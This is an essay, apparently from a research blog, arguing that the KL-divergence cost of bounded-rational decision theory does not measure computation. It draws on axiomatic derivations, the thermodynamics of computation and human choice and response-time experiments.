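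The operator also has to know the whole state. Suppose instead that the operator sees one string of 1,000 bits, the machine's own sensors pick up another, and the right action is yes or no depending on whether the number of positions where both strings have a 1 is even. The machine's string might have a single 1, in any position, so a message that always lets the machine act correctly must reveal every bit of the operator's string. That takes 1,000 bits, although the mutual information between the full state and the action is at most 1 bit.

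A narrow pathway inside a brain could be the link if the regions before it had already computed the action. Policy complexity would then be a reasonable cost for using the pathway, but the computation in those regions would have to be accounted for separately. *Information is not enough*, a 2022 workshop talk, argues more generally that information is a resource or a constraint and isn't sufficient as a computational theory of intelligence. It attributes recent progress in cognitive science to combining information theory with expected utility and with principled methods of approximate computation. Someone who justifies KL by the capacity of a link can keep it as a cost of transmission, but can't claim that it measures the computation behind a decision.

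## Do the axioms and the physics behind the KL cost tie it to computation?

In their 2012 paper, Ortega and Braun derived the KL cost from three axioms about the cost of changing a state of information, not from a sampler or a communication channel. They added an argument from physics, which they apply to any agent with a physical body. If the axioms hold for running time, or if the physics determines how much energy a calculation takes, KL measures computation whatever mechanism the agent uses.

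### Three axioms and a logarithm

In this derivation, deliberating means ruling out possibilities. The agent narrows a set of possibilities B to a smaller subset A, and p is the probability of A given B. Ortega and Braun allow the cost of this narrowing to be in dollars, time or any other unit of effort, and they assume three things about it. First, the cost depends only on p, through a function f(p) that is the same in every decision problem. Second, narrowing B to A in two steps costs as much in total as doing it in one. Third, reaching a less probable set costs more.

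These assumptions force f to be a logarithm. If one step keeps a fraction p of the probability and the next keeps a fraction r of what remains, adding the costs gives

f(pr) = f(p) + f(r).

Let c be the cost of ruling out half of the probability. Reaching a set with probability 1/4 then costs 2c, and reaching one with probability 1/1,024 costs 10c. Twelve steps that each keep 1/3 of the probability leave 1/531,441. This lies between 1/2¹⁹ and 1/2²⁰, so the twelve steps together cost between 19c and 20c, and each costs between 1.58c and 1.67c. Longer sequences narrow the range for each step toward c log₂ 3, or about 1.585c. The cost of reaching a set with probability p is therefore −c log₂ p, which leaves only the unit c to be set by the inverse temperature.

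In *Why does every choice come with an entropy tax?*, Ortega (2024) describes the axioms as essentially Shannon's axioms for entropy and calls the resulting cost unavoidable and universal. The mathematics is correct, so whether the cost is unavoidable depends on the axioms.

### Equally probable results that take unequal work

A phone book with 2²⁰ entries, about a million, is sorted by name. Finding a given name takes about 20 comparisons, because each one halves the number of entries left to search. Finding the owner of a given number means reading about half a million entries on average. Both searches end at one entry out of 2²⁰, so the axioms give both a KL cost of 20 bits.

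The assumption that only the probability matters fails here. The gap between the two searches grows without limit as the book gets larger. The same is true of yes-or-no questions, where every answer can have a default probability of one half however long it takes to find.

We can't drop this assumption and keep the others. Ortega and Braun require that one change costs more than another if and only if it is less probable, which implies that equally probable changes cost the same. In a footnote, they justify this requirement by optimal codes, which give frequent events short codewords. That is a good reason if the resource is message length, because the designer of a code chooses the lengths to fit the probabilities, but nobody chooses how long a calculation takes in this way.

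The assumption that costs add up fits the running time of successive steps, but not working memory, which a program can reuse. Two stages that each need a megabyte can share the same one. The assumption also implies that the order of the steps doesn't change the total, but order can affect running time. In a phone book, finding the Smiths first and then looking for John among them is quick, whereas finding all the Johns first means reading the whole book.

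The three axioms don't quite give KL as the total cost. They give the cost of narrowing a set of possibilities, which can also change the probabilities of the actions. As in the search model, the total cost is the KL plus an average cost for the individual actions, which the theory turns into utilities. The total can therefore be positive when KL is zero. If deliberation rules out half of the possibilities under every action, it has a cost of 1 bit under the axioms but leaves the policy unchanged.

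We can also calculate the lowest total cost of reaching a given policy. Let P be the share of the probability that survives deliberation. An action's surviving probability can't exceed its original probability, so P times the policy's probability of an action is at most the default's. P is therefore at most 1 divided by the maximum ratio of the policy's probability to the default's, and the cost is at least the logarithm of that ratio. This logarithm determines how long rejection sampling takes, and it can be far larger than the KL. For the policy with a 1% favourite, it is 33.4 bits, while the KL is 0.32.

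### Building the cost from small transfers

In 2019, Gottwald and Braun instead built the cost from small steps. Their *elementary computation* moves some probability from one option to another that is at least as likely. Economists call the reverse a Pigou–Dalton transfer, which takes income from a richer person and gives it to a poorer one. For example, three elementary computations, each moving 1/12 from a different action to the first, turn a uniform default over four actions into the policy (1/2, 1/6, 1/6, 1/6).

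If elementary computations and relabellings lead from one distribution to another, the second has less uncertainty. Mathematicians call this order majorization. One checks it by sorting both distributions from the most to the least likely option and comparing their running totals. Majorization does not rank (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) against (2/5, 2/5, 1/5), because the first has the larger total after one option (0.5 against 0.4) and the second has the larger total after two (0.8 against 0.75). Any single number would rank them or make them equal, which is why *Order-theoretic models for decision-making* (2024) calls it imperfect to replace the order with Shannon entropy.

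Many cost functions respect this order. Gottwald and Braun consider an agent that first chooses a group of options and then an option within the group. They prove that KL is the only cost, up to a constant factor, that always equals the sum of the costs of the two steps. For a large class of other costs, deciding in one step costs at least as much as that sum, so splitting the decision may lower the cost. For a uniform default over N options, one cost in this class is N times the sum of the squared probabilities, minus 1. Settling on one option out of 1,024 then costs 1,023, which is also the number of comparisons in a one-by-one search for the largest of 1,024 numbers. Ten successive choices between two halves cost only 10, the same as the KL in bits. On this basis, they suggest that KL might be a lower bound.

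This works only if every choice between two halves takes the same amount of computation, which is another form of the assumption that only the probability matters. In the phone book, one comparison shows which half contains a name, but finding which half contains a number requires reading at least part of the book.

In this construction, with a uniform default, swapping the probabilities of two options doesn't change the KL cost, so being certain of a wrong answer has the same cost as being certain of the right one. With a non-uniform default, relabelling the options preserves the cost if the default's probabilities move with the policy's, and options with the same default probability remain interchangeable. Suppose a student takes an exam with four options per question and copies the answer key of a different exam. The KL from a uniform default is 2 bits per question, the same as for a student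 who works out every answer. A learned default gives the same result if both keys use the four options equally often. The copying student's lower score appears in the utility, but the cost depends only on how much uncertainty falls.

Uncertainty can also rise during a calculation. A chess player might be 90% set on a sacrifice rather than a quiet move, think for another ten minutes, find a strong reply to it and end up undecided. The KL from an even default falls from 0.53 bits to zero. Gottwald and Braun define a decision-making process as one in which every step reduces uncertainty relative to the default, so their definition excludes the player's deliberation.

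They acknowledge that the link between their costs and actual resources "depends on the details of the underlying process" and on which resource one counts. For example, they point out that one-by-one search and halving search differ in running time. They also note that a search space of programs "would be far more detailed" than their space of distributions.

### The molecule in a box

The argument from physics begins with the fact that an agent can process information only by changing the state of some physical system. Ortega and Braun's example is a single gas molecule that moves freely in a box between two pistons, at a constant temperature T. The upper part of the box makes up a fraction p of the volume, so the molecule is there with probability p. To make sure that it is there, one pushes the lower piston up until only the upper part remains. If one does this slowly, it takes work of

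kT ln(1/p),

where k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy.

For half of the box, the work is kT ln 2. This is also Landauer's bound, the least heat that a device must release to erase a random bit (Landauer, 1961). *Time, Space, and Energy in Reversible Computing* (Vitányi, 2005) gives its value as about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. Ortega and Braun cite this survey when they leave running time and memory to future work.

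The same reasoning covers more than two positions. If a device is equally likely to hold any of N actions, changing its distribution to the agent's policy lowers its entropy by exactly the policy's KL from the uniform default. The minimum work is then the KL in bits times 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The same formula holds for any other default that the device settles into when left alone. In the four-action example, the minimum is 6 × 10⁻²¹ joules for a policy that always takes the best action and about 6 × 10⁻²² joules for one that takes it half the time.

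KL is therefore a real physical minimum for setting a memory, but whoever pushes the piston must already know which half is right. Pushing the molecule into either half takes the same work. If the right half depends on a hard yes-or-no question, something has to answer that question before either piston moves, and the formula doesn't include that calculation.

The minimum also assumes that the memory starts in a random state. *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon* (Bennett, 2011) points out that copying data into a blank memory is reversible, so in principle it has no minimum. An agent whose default policy is a coin toss can still write its decision into a blank memory, because the default describes what the agent would do without deliberating and doesn't require any physical part of the agent to be random.

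The agent also doesn't have to lose the energy. *The Thermodynamic Complexity of Circuits* (Condon, Doty and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar box to explain that letting the piston back slowly recovers all the work that went into a slow compression. Only the *entropy production* is permanently lost, which is the heat released minus the fall in the device's entropy, with both in bits. *Strengthened second law for periodic processes* (2026) notes that the heat depends on the physical mechanism, while the fall in entropy doesn't. KL corresponds to the fall in entropy, so it leaves out the part that depends on how a machine works.

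When a machine turns states into actions, a policy with higher complexity can even produce a smaller fall in entropy. Suppose the machine replaces a random string of 1,000 bits with a yes or a no. If it always writes yes, the entropy falls by 1,000 bits. If it writes whether the number of ones is even, the entropy falls by only 999 bits, because the answer is still random. For any deterministic policy, the fall is the entropy of the state minus the policy complexity, so the policy with the higher complexity has the lower thermodynamic minimum.

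### Long calculations with a tiny minimum

Landauer expected the minimum energy of a calculation to grow with its length. Most programs take many logically irreversible steps, in which two different machine states lead to the same next state, so the previous state can't be recovered from the next one. A calculation of 2¹⁰⁰ steps that erased one random bit per step would release at least 3.6 × 10⁹ joules, or about a megawatt-hour.

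In 1973 Charles Bennett showed how to avoid this. The machine runs the program and records every step on a separate history tape. It copies the answer into a blank part of its memory, then runs the program backwards, using the history to undo each step and clearing it along the way. At the end the memory contains only the input and the answer. No step loses information, so Landauer's bound doesn't apply to any of them. If the machine later erases a yes-or-no answer, the minimum is 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, even if the calculation took 2¹⁰⁰ steps. The KL from an even default is 1 bit, which matches this minimum, but neither number depends on the length of the calculation.

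Bennett's original method can need as much extra memory as the program has steps. Later versions need much less, but Condon and colleagues report that it is still unknown whether reversible machines can always match ordinary ones in both time and memory, up to constant factors. A reversible machine also has to keep its input. An agent that faces a new state every second eventually has to erase the old ones, and the minimum energy this takes depends on how much information they contain.

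If a computation has to finish quickly, the energy it loses can depend on its number of steps. In theory, a computer made of colliding billiard balls, isolated from all outside heat and noise, could run at constant speed without losing any energy. But for machines that exchange heat with their surroundings, Bennett writes that the energy lost per step approaches zero as the machine slows towards a standstill. Without a push, such a machine can wander back and forth at random, and Condon and colleagues give its time to finish t steps as of order t². A small push at every step prevents this delay, but the total energy lost then grows with the number of steps. Some later designs may avoid that growth. In any case, the lost energy is entropy production, which is not part of KL.

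More computation can even lower the minimum. Suppose a memory holds the first billion binary digits of π and the agent needs the space. Erasing the digits one by one, as if they were random, releases at least 3 × 10⁻¹² joules. But the agent can instead recompute the digits reversibly with a short program, subtract them from the stored copy and undo the calculation. That leaves only the program to erase, which might be a few thousand bits. Vitányi shows more generally that, for every large enough n, there are n-bit records with a series of about ½√n increasing time limits, each of which allows a lower minimum than the one before.

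*Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) reviews a set of axioms for thermodynamic cost that fits these results. A reversible computation has no cost, and any other computation costs the number of bits the machine irreversibly takes in or erases. Unlike Ortega and Braun's axioms, these allow two calculations with equally probable answers to differ in cost, but a longer calculation still doesn't have to cost more.

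### The heat of running a program

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2019), in *Thermodynamic costs of Turing Machines*, calculate the heat for a universal machine, which can run any program. They first consider an ideal machine that produces no entropy when its input is a string of random bits. Apart from a constant, the heat it releases when running a program is

kT ln 2 × (length of the program − length of the shortest program with the same output).

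If a program is 1,000 bits long and the shortest program for its output is 400 bits long, the machine releases about 600 bits of heat, or 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules. The heat is the same whether the program stops after a thousand steps or after 2¹⁰⁰. Running the shortest program for an output releases no more than a fixed amount of heat, however complex the output is.

Their other ideal machine releases heat in proportion to the number of bits needed to recover the program from its output. On any input, a machine whose heat a program can calculate releases at most a constant amount less heat than this one, where the constant depends on the machine being compared. Unlike KL from an ordinary default, both formulas contain description lengths, but neither contains the number of steps.

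Condon and colleagues study how energy loss differs between circuits that compute the same function. Their simplest example reports whether n random bits are all ones. One circuit combines the bits in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on, which takes about log₂ n rounds. Its entropy production grows at least in proportion to n. Another circuit adds one bit at a time and takes about n rounds, but its entropy production stays below a fixed limit for any n. After a few bits, the running result is almost certainly "no", so there is hardly any uncertainty left to erase. Both circuits implement the same policy, with the same KL.

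Entropy production doesn't measure the number of gates either. One standard circuit for sorting n random bits uses a number of gates proportional to n(log n)², but its entropy production is proportional only to n. These figures assume ideal gates that work infinitely slowly. *Phase transitions in time complexity of Brownian circuits* (2025) calls the way thermodynamic limits translate into computing time "an open and actively debated problem".

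Actual computers use far more energy than these limits require. In 2005, Vitányi put the energy of one bit operation at about 10⁻¹⁷ joules, more than 3,000 times Landauer's bound. At that rate, a calculation of 10¹⁵ bit operations uses about 0.01 joules and one of 10¹⁸ uses about 10 joules, even if both give a yes-or-no answer with a KL of 1 bit.

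## Which cost do measurements of human decisions track?

KL could describe the cost of human decisions even though neither the axioms nor the physics makes it a measure of computation. Psychologists and economists have tested this by recording choices and response times, and by asking people what they would pay to avoid a task.

### Learning which key to press

In *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*, Lai and Gershman (2024) asked 200 people online to learn which of three keys to press for each of three pictures. People saw one picture at a time, usually had two seconds to answer, and then found out whether they had earned a reward. Lai and Gershman estimated each person's policy complexity from which keys they pressed for which pictures. Across people, policy complexity correlated with response time in six conditions, with correlations from 0.51 to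 0.67, so it accounts for 26% to 45% of the variance in response time.

Such a correlation could simply mean that careful people are slower and more accurate. Changing the task gives stronger evidence. In one version, two of the three pictures had the same best key. When Lai and Gershman cut the time limit to one second, policy complexity fell, and people pressed this common key more often for the third picture, where it was wrong. Mistakes with the less common key didn't increase. A policy compression model predicts this pattern, because its default favours frequent actions.

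In another version, one key was correct for all three pictures, and two of the pictures also had a second key that earned the same reward. Lai and Gershman found that people preferred the shared key, but only by about a third of a standard deviation. An agent that optimized only reward and policy complexity would eventually press the shared key every time, because that earns full reward at a policy complexity of 0 bits.

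Policy complexity also doesn't fully explain response times. In some conditions it rises as people learn, while their responses keep getting faster, so Lai and Gershman added a term for how uncertain the choice is. When they showed one picture three times as often as the others, people answered faster, but their policy complexity didn't change measurably.

Liu, Gershman and Bari (2025), in *Quantifying the Cost of Context Sensitivity in Decision-Making*, used similar tasks to find out how the cost grows with policy complexity. They assumed that people subtract a mental cost from their reward and then maximise what is left per unit of time. They compared a model without a mental cost, one with a cost proportional to policy complexity, and one that adds a term for its square. The table gives the improvement in each model's score, which is the logarithm of the probability it assigns to data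 left out of the fit:

| What varied | People | Gain from a proportional cost | Further gain from a squared term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause between decisions: 0, 0.5 or 2 seconds | 97 | 538 | 28 |
| 2, 4 or 6 pictures, with six keys | 99 | 276 | 37 |
| 2, 6 or 7 pictures, with as many keys | 153 | 606 | 34 |
| Large reward of 0.025 or 2.5 cents | 119 | 244 | 127 |

Most of the improvement comes from including a cost at all, but the squared term helps in every experiment. Its largest gain, in the last row, depends on an extra assumption. In the low-reward condition, a right answer earned at most 0.001 cents more than a wrong one, but people still tried to get it right. To fit this behavior, Liu and colleagues assumed that being right felt worth 75% as much as in the high-reward condition.

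A squared cost conflicts with the axioms of Ortega and Braun, which require the costs of successive steps to add up. If the cost were the square of the number of bits, two 1-bit decisions would cost 2 units in total and one 2-bit decision would cost 4. The best policy would still have the Boltzmann form, but each extra bit would cost more than the last, so no single inverse temperature would describe a person across tasks.

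None of these tasks has more than seven pictures, and someone who knows the right keys has nothing to calculate. Liu and colleagues write that the cost in their experiments reflects the burden of memorising which key goes with which picture, and call for experiments that depend less on memory. When every picture has its own key, going from two pictures to seven raises the complexity of the best policy from 1 bit to 2.8 bits, but also raises the size of the table people have to remember from 2 bits to about 20. The experiments that varied the number of pictures therefore can't separate a cost of information from a cost of storage. Storage can't explain everything, though, because the squared term also helped in the two experiments that always used four pictures.

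### More pictures without more bits

An older data set by Collins and Frank separates the two better. Their 78 participants learned between two and six pictures at a time but always had three keys, so policy complexity could never exceed log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. It reaches this limit both with three pictures that each have their own key and with six pictures that share keys in twos, but the six pictures give participants twice as many picture-key pairs to remember.

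Fang and Sims analysed these data in *Computationally Rational Reinforcement Learning*. The best policy was almost equally complex for every number of pictures, but with more pictures, people learned less efficiently and their policies became less complex. A limit on policy complexity does not explain this. Fang and Sims therefore added a cost for recognising the picture, measured as the mutual information between the picture and the person's internal representation of it. If recognition is perfect and the pictures are equally frequent, the mutual information is 1 bit for two pictures and 2.58 bits for six.

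The model with both policy complexity and recognition reproduces the effect, but most of its better fit comes from letting the inverse temperature vary with the number of pictures. The inverse temperature sets how heavily each bit counts against reward, and the policy-complexity model does not explain why it should vary. With one inverse temperature throughout, that model has a negative log-likelihood of 26,300 (lower is better). Allowing a different inverse temperature for each number of pictures reduces this to 25,890, and adding recognition reduces it to 25,785.

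Garrido-Pérez and colleagues point out another gap. Compare a policy that takes the same action in every state with one that spreads its choices over four actions, in the same proportions in every state. Both have a policy complexity of zero, but a person has to remember only one action to follow the constant policy and several probabilities to follow the mixed one. They propose the cost

I(S;A) + η H(A|S),

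where I(S;A) is the policy complexity, H(A|S) is the average uncertainty about the action once the state is known, and η is a number from 0 up to but not including 1. If η is 0.25, choosing evenly among four actions costs 0.5 bits. The extra term makes the best policy more decisive. In the problem with four equally likely states at an inverse temperature of ln 3, setting η to 0.5 raises the probability of the best action from 1/2 to 3/4.

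The proposal fits the finding that people respond more slowly when their choice is uncertain, but Garrido-Pérez and colleagues leave tests against human data to future work. The proposal also doesn't make the cost depend on calculation, because the new term is zero for every deterministic policy. It would still assign the same cost to reporting whether one switch is on as to reporting whether an even number of thirty switches are on.

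### Hick's law and its exceptions

The link between response time and bits is much older than policy compression. In 1952, William Hick reported that the time people take to respond to one of N equally likely signals grows with the logarithm of N:

response time = a + b log₂ N.

Each signal has its own response, so a person who makes no mistakes has a policy complexity of log₂ N bits, and b is the time per bit. Hick explained the law by the limited capacity of a communication channel, the explanation Laming rejected. Whatever the mechanism, if KL determined how long a decision takes, b would be the same for every rule that connects signals with responses.

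b depends strongly on the rule. *Age-related dedifferentiation of cognitive and motor slowing* reports a pilot experiment in which six young adults reached for a button when a light came on. Each bit added 31 milliseconds when they reached for the button that the light indicated (the direct rule) and 68 milliseconds when they reached for the one on the opposite side (the reversed rule). Choosing the right one of eight buttons has a KL of 3 bits under either rule, but those bits added 93 milliseconds under the direct rule and 204 under the reversed one. Six people are a small sample, although the figure for the direct rule is close to the 27 milliseconds per bit found in nine earlier studies.

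For other responses, b is zero. Berryhill, Kveraga and colleagues (2005), in *Effect of uncertainty on the time course for selection of verbal name*, summarise experiments in which the time people took to start moving their eyes to a target didn't depend on the number of possible targets. Practice can also reduce b to zero. According to *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, well-trained people respond equally fast however many options they have.

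A change in the default policy doesn't explain why practice makes people faster. If eight signals are equally likely and each has its own button, an experienced person still presses each button an eighth of the time, so the policy complexity remains 3 bits while the time per bit falls.

Memory also explains part of Hick's law. When there are fewer signals, each one occurs more often and has occurred more recently. van ‘t Wout (2017), in *The contribution of stimulus frequency and recency to set-size effects*, kept frequency and recency constant for some of the signals, which removed about two-thirds of the effect of the number of signals on response time. The remaining third depends on the number of alternatives.

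### Puzzles of different difficulty

Other experiments vary how hard it is to work out the answer. In the knapsack problem, a person chooses items with different weights and values to get the highest total value without exceeding a weight limit. Murawski and Bossaerts (2016), in *How Humans Solve Complex Problems*, found that people did worse on instances that are harder for a computer. According to *Uncertainty and computational complexity*, each instance had 10 to 12 items, and a screen added up the weights and values of any set people tried. They had five minutes but almost never used it all. Only a minority found the best set, and those who did seemed not to realise it.

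*Not so smart?* used the same eight instances. It measured the difficulty of each by how many items one has to choose by trial and error before a simple rule can complete the best set. The rule adds the remaining items in order of value per unit of weight. People solved about half of the instances overall and a smaller share of the difficult ones.

With a uniform default over all subsets of 12 items, always choosing the best subset has a KL of 12 bits, whether or not the simple rule finds it immediately. A KL theory can still predict some effect of difficulty, because a Boltzmann policy at a fixed temperature chooses the best subset less often when many others are almost as valuable. This complication doesn't arise for questions with only a right and a wrong answer.

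*Task-independent metrics of computational hardness predict human cognitive performance* (Franco, Doroc and colleagues, 2022) used three such tasks. People decided whether a route through 20 cities could be short enough, whether some setting of five variables satisfied a 3-SAT formula, or, in the knapsack task, whether some selection from six items could reach a target value within a weight limit. Random instances are hardest for algorithms when their constraints are tight enough that about half of the instances have a solution. On these instances, the odds of a correct answer were lower by a factor of about 8 for routes, 5 for 3-SAT and 4 for knapsacks. People also spent about 5 seconds longer on the hard routes and, for a given number of clauses in the formula, 16 seconds longer on the hard 3-SAT instances.

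With a 50/50 default, KL is lower on the hard instances, even though people spent more time on them. Someone who is right 95% of the time is 0.71 bits from the default, and someone who is right 75% of the time is only 0.19 bits from it.

A defender could object that the default need not be even. Instances with few constraints nearly always have a solution and those with many constraints rarely do, so people might expect a yes or a no before they start. Suppose the default gives the usual answer a probability of 95%. For 3-SAT, the comparison is then:

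| Number of conditions | Usual answer | KL of the usual answer, even default | KL of the usual answer, adapted default | Time compared with hard instances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few | Yes | 1 bit | 0.07 bits | 39 seconds less |
| Intermediate (hard) | Either | 1 bit | 1 bit | – |
| Many | No | 1 bit | 0.07 bits | 8 seconds more |

The adapted default explains why people are quick when there are few conditions, but it predicts that they should be just as quick when there are many. People took longest when there were many, and Franco and colleagues point out that those instances had more conditions to read. For routes, the instances with the tightest constraints took about as long as the hard ones, which doesn't fit the adapted default either.

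KL does better if it measures the search for a solution instead of the final yes-or-no answer. Five true-or-false variables have 32 possible settings. If the default policy is uniform over these settings, narrowing it down to the solutions has a KL of 5 bits when there is one solution and 2 bits when there are eight. People were faster and more accurate when there were more solutions, as expected if they tried settings at random. But difficulty also affected their performance on instances without a solution, where random trials would always fail. Franco and colleagues conclude that people ruled out many possibilities without checking them individually.

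### Paying to avoid a rule

Economists have measured the cost of following a rule more directly. In *What Makes a Rule Complex?*, Oprea asked people to respond to a series of random letters by following rules such as "type x until you see a b, then type y". They earned money only if all twenty responses were correct. Oprea then measured how much they would pay to avoid following each rule again.

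One can describe such a rule as a machine with a few internal states, which determine the response and what the next letter changes. There were always two possible letters and two possible responses, so every rule has a KL of 1 bit per response from a uniform default. Assuming that both letters are equally likely, we can also calculate the policy complexity over twenty responses:

| Rule | States in the description | Policy complexity per response |
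|---|---|---|
| Switch from x to y for good after the first b | 2 | 0.47 bits |
| Switch to y after a b and back to x after an a | 2 | 1.00 bits |
| The same rule, with the cycle spelled out twice | 4 | 1.00 bits |
| Switch to y after an a, to x after a b, to y after another b, and start over after an a | 4 | 1.00 bits |
| Switch to y after three b's, and start over after an a | 4 | 0.75 bits |

Policy complexity correctly predicts some comparisons. The rule with three b's has 1.6 times the policy complexity of switching for good, and people paid twice as much to avoid it and took three times as long to carry it out.

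But the experiment's main result is that people pay more to avoid rules with more states. Policy complexity doesn't depend on the number of states. For example, the rule that switches back and forth has the same policy complexity as the rule in the fourth row, which needs twice as many states. An agent has to keep track of its current state, which takes 1 bit of working memory for two states and 2 bits for four.

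The most direct evidence comes from the rule with the cycle spelled out twice. It prescribes the same response to every series of letters as the shorter version, so the two are the same policy and have the same KL from any default. People could have simplified it, but they found it no less complex than similar rules that need four states. They apparently carry out the procedure they are given, even when a simpler one would produce the same actions. Oprea also found that people paid less to avoid a rule after practising it, and more if they had to follow it in their heads, though neither changes the policy.

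In *Complexity and Procedural Choice*, Banovetz and Oprea (2023) gave people a task whose best rule was moderately complex. Most people used simpler rules that often earned less. When a computer kept track of past events for them, so that they no longer had to keep track of states, people switched to the best rule. That rule responds to any given history in the same way with or without the computer's help, so its KL from a given default is also the same.

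Working memory has a similar effect in the N-back task, in which people see a series of letters and say whether each one matches the letter N places earlier. Otto, Westbrook and Daunizeau report in *Why is cognitive effort experienced as costly?* that people find the task more effortful as N increases, and that they give up money or accept physical pain to avoid the hardest versions. The answer is always "match" or "no match", so if matches are equally common at every N, the best policy's KL doesn't depend on N. But the memory needed grows with N, since remembering one of eight equally common letters takes 3 bits and remembering three takes 9.

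Otto and colleagues show how an information cost could still explain this. They trained artificial neural networks on the task and compared their internal activity before and after each letter. The KL divergence between the two was larger for the 2-back task, because the network also had to store the letter it would need next. This is a cost of changing what the system represents, which can't be calculated from the policy alone. Otto and colleagues add that the energy needed to change a belief may also depend on how the brain implements the change, which KL divergence doesn't measure.

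### Separating information from calculation

These experiments support a limited version of the claim that agents behave as if KL were a cost. When people have to recall a few learned responses, they favour frequent actions and use less information about the state than would earn them the most. The experiments don't show that this holds for all bounded agents. A computer with a table of keys can look up one of seven pictures as fast as one of two, so the relation between bits and response time in people may come from how their memory works.

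The evidence against KL as a measure of computation also has limits. Response time doesn't reliably track the number of steps, because people can stop early or let their minds wander, and Otto and colleagues note that ratings of effort depend on the context as well as the task. The puzzles were also small, with 32 settings of the variables or 64 sets of items, and Franco and colleagues kept the size of each problem fixed. The results therefore show that people find some instances harder than others of the same size. They don't show how the work grows with size, which is what the theorems about hard problems describe. Still, a claim about all bounded agents has to hold for people too, and a cost that depends only on the policy can't explain why two descriptions of the same policy differ in difficulty.

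An experiment could measure the effects of both KL and the amount of calculation in one task. Suppose people see a row of eight lights, with one, two, four or eight of them marked. They press one key if an odd number of the marked lights are on and another if the number is even. Both answers are equally common. Marking more lights requires more calculation, but the KL of always being right remains 1 bit. The rule also stays the same, so people have nothing new to memorise.

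To vary the information instead, the experimenter could mark all eight lights every time and make "odd" the right answer in 90% of trials. This reduces the policy complexity of always answering correctly from 1 bit to 0.47 bits but leaves the calculation unchanged. People might press "odd" without counting, so the experimenter should pay only for twenty correct answers in a row, which someone who always presses "odd" would achieve in 12% of runs. Fitting response times to the number of marked lights and the number of bits would show how much each contributes. If KL measured computation, the coefficient for marked lights would be zero.

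People may also take in more information when more lights are marked. A further condition could address this by having people judge whether the row of eight lights, read as a binary number, is divisible by three. They would have to read almost the whole row, as they do for odd or even, and the answer would again have a KL of 1 bit if yes and no were equally common. Any extra time would then come mainly from the calculation.
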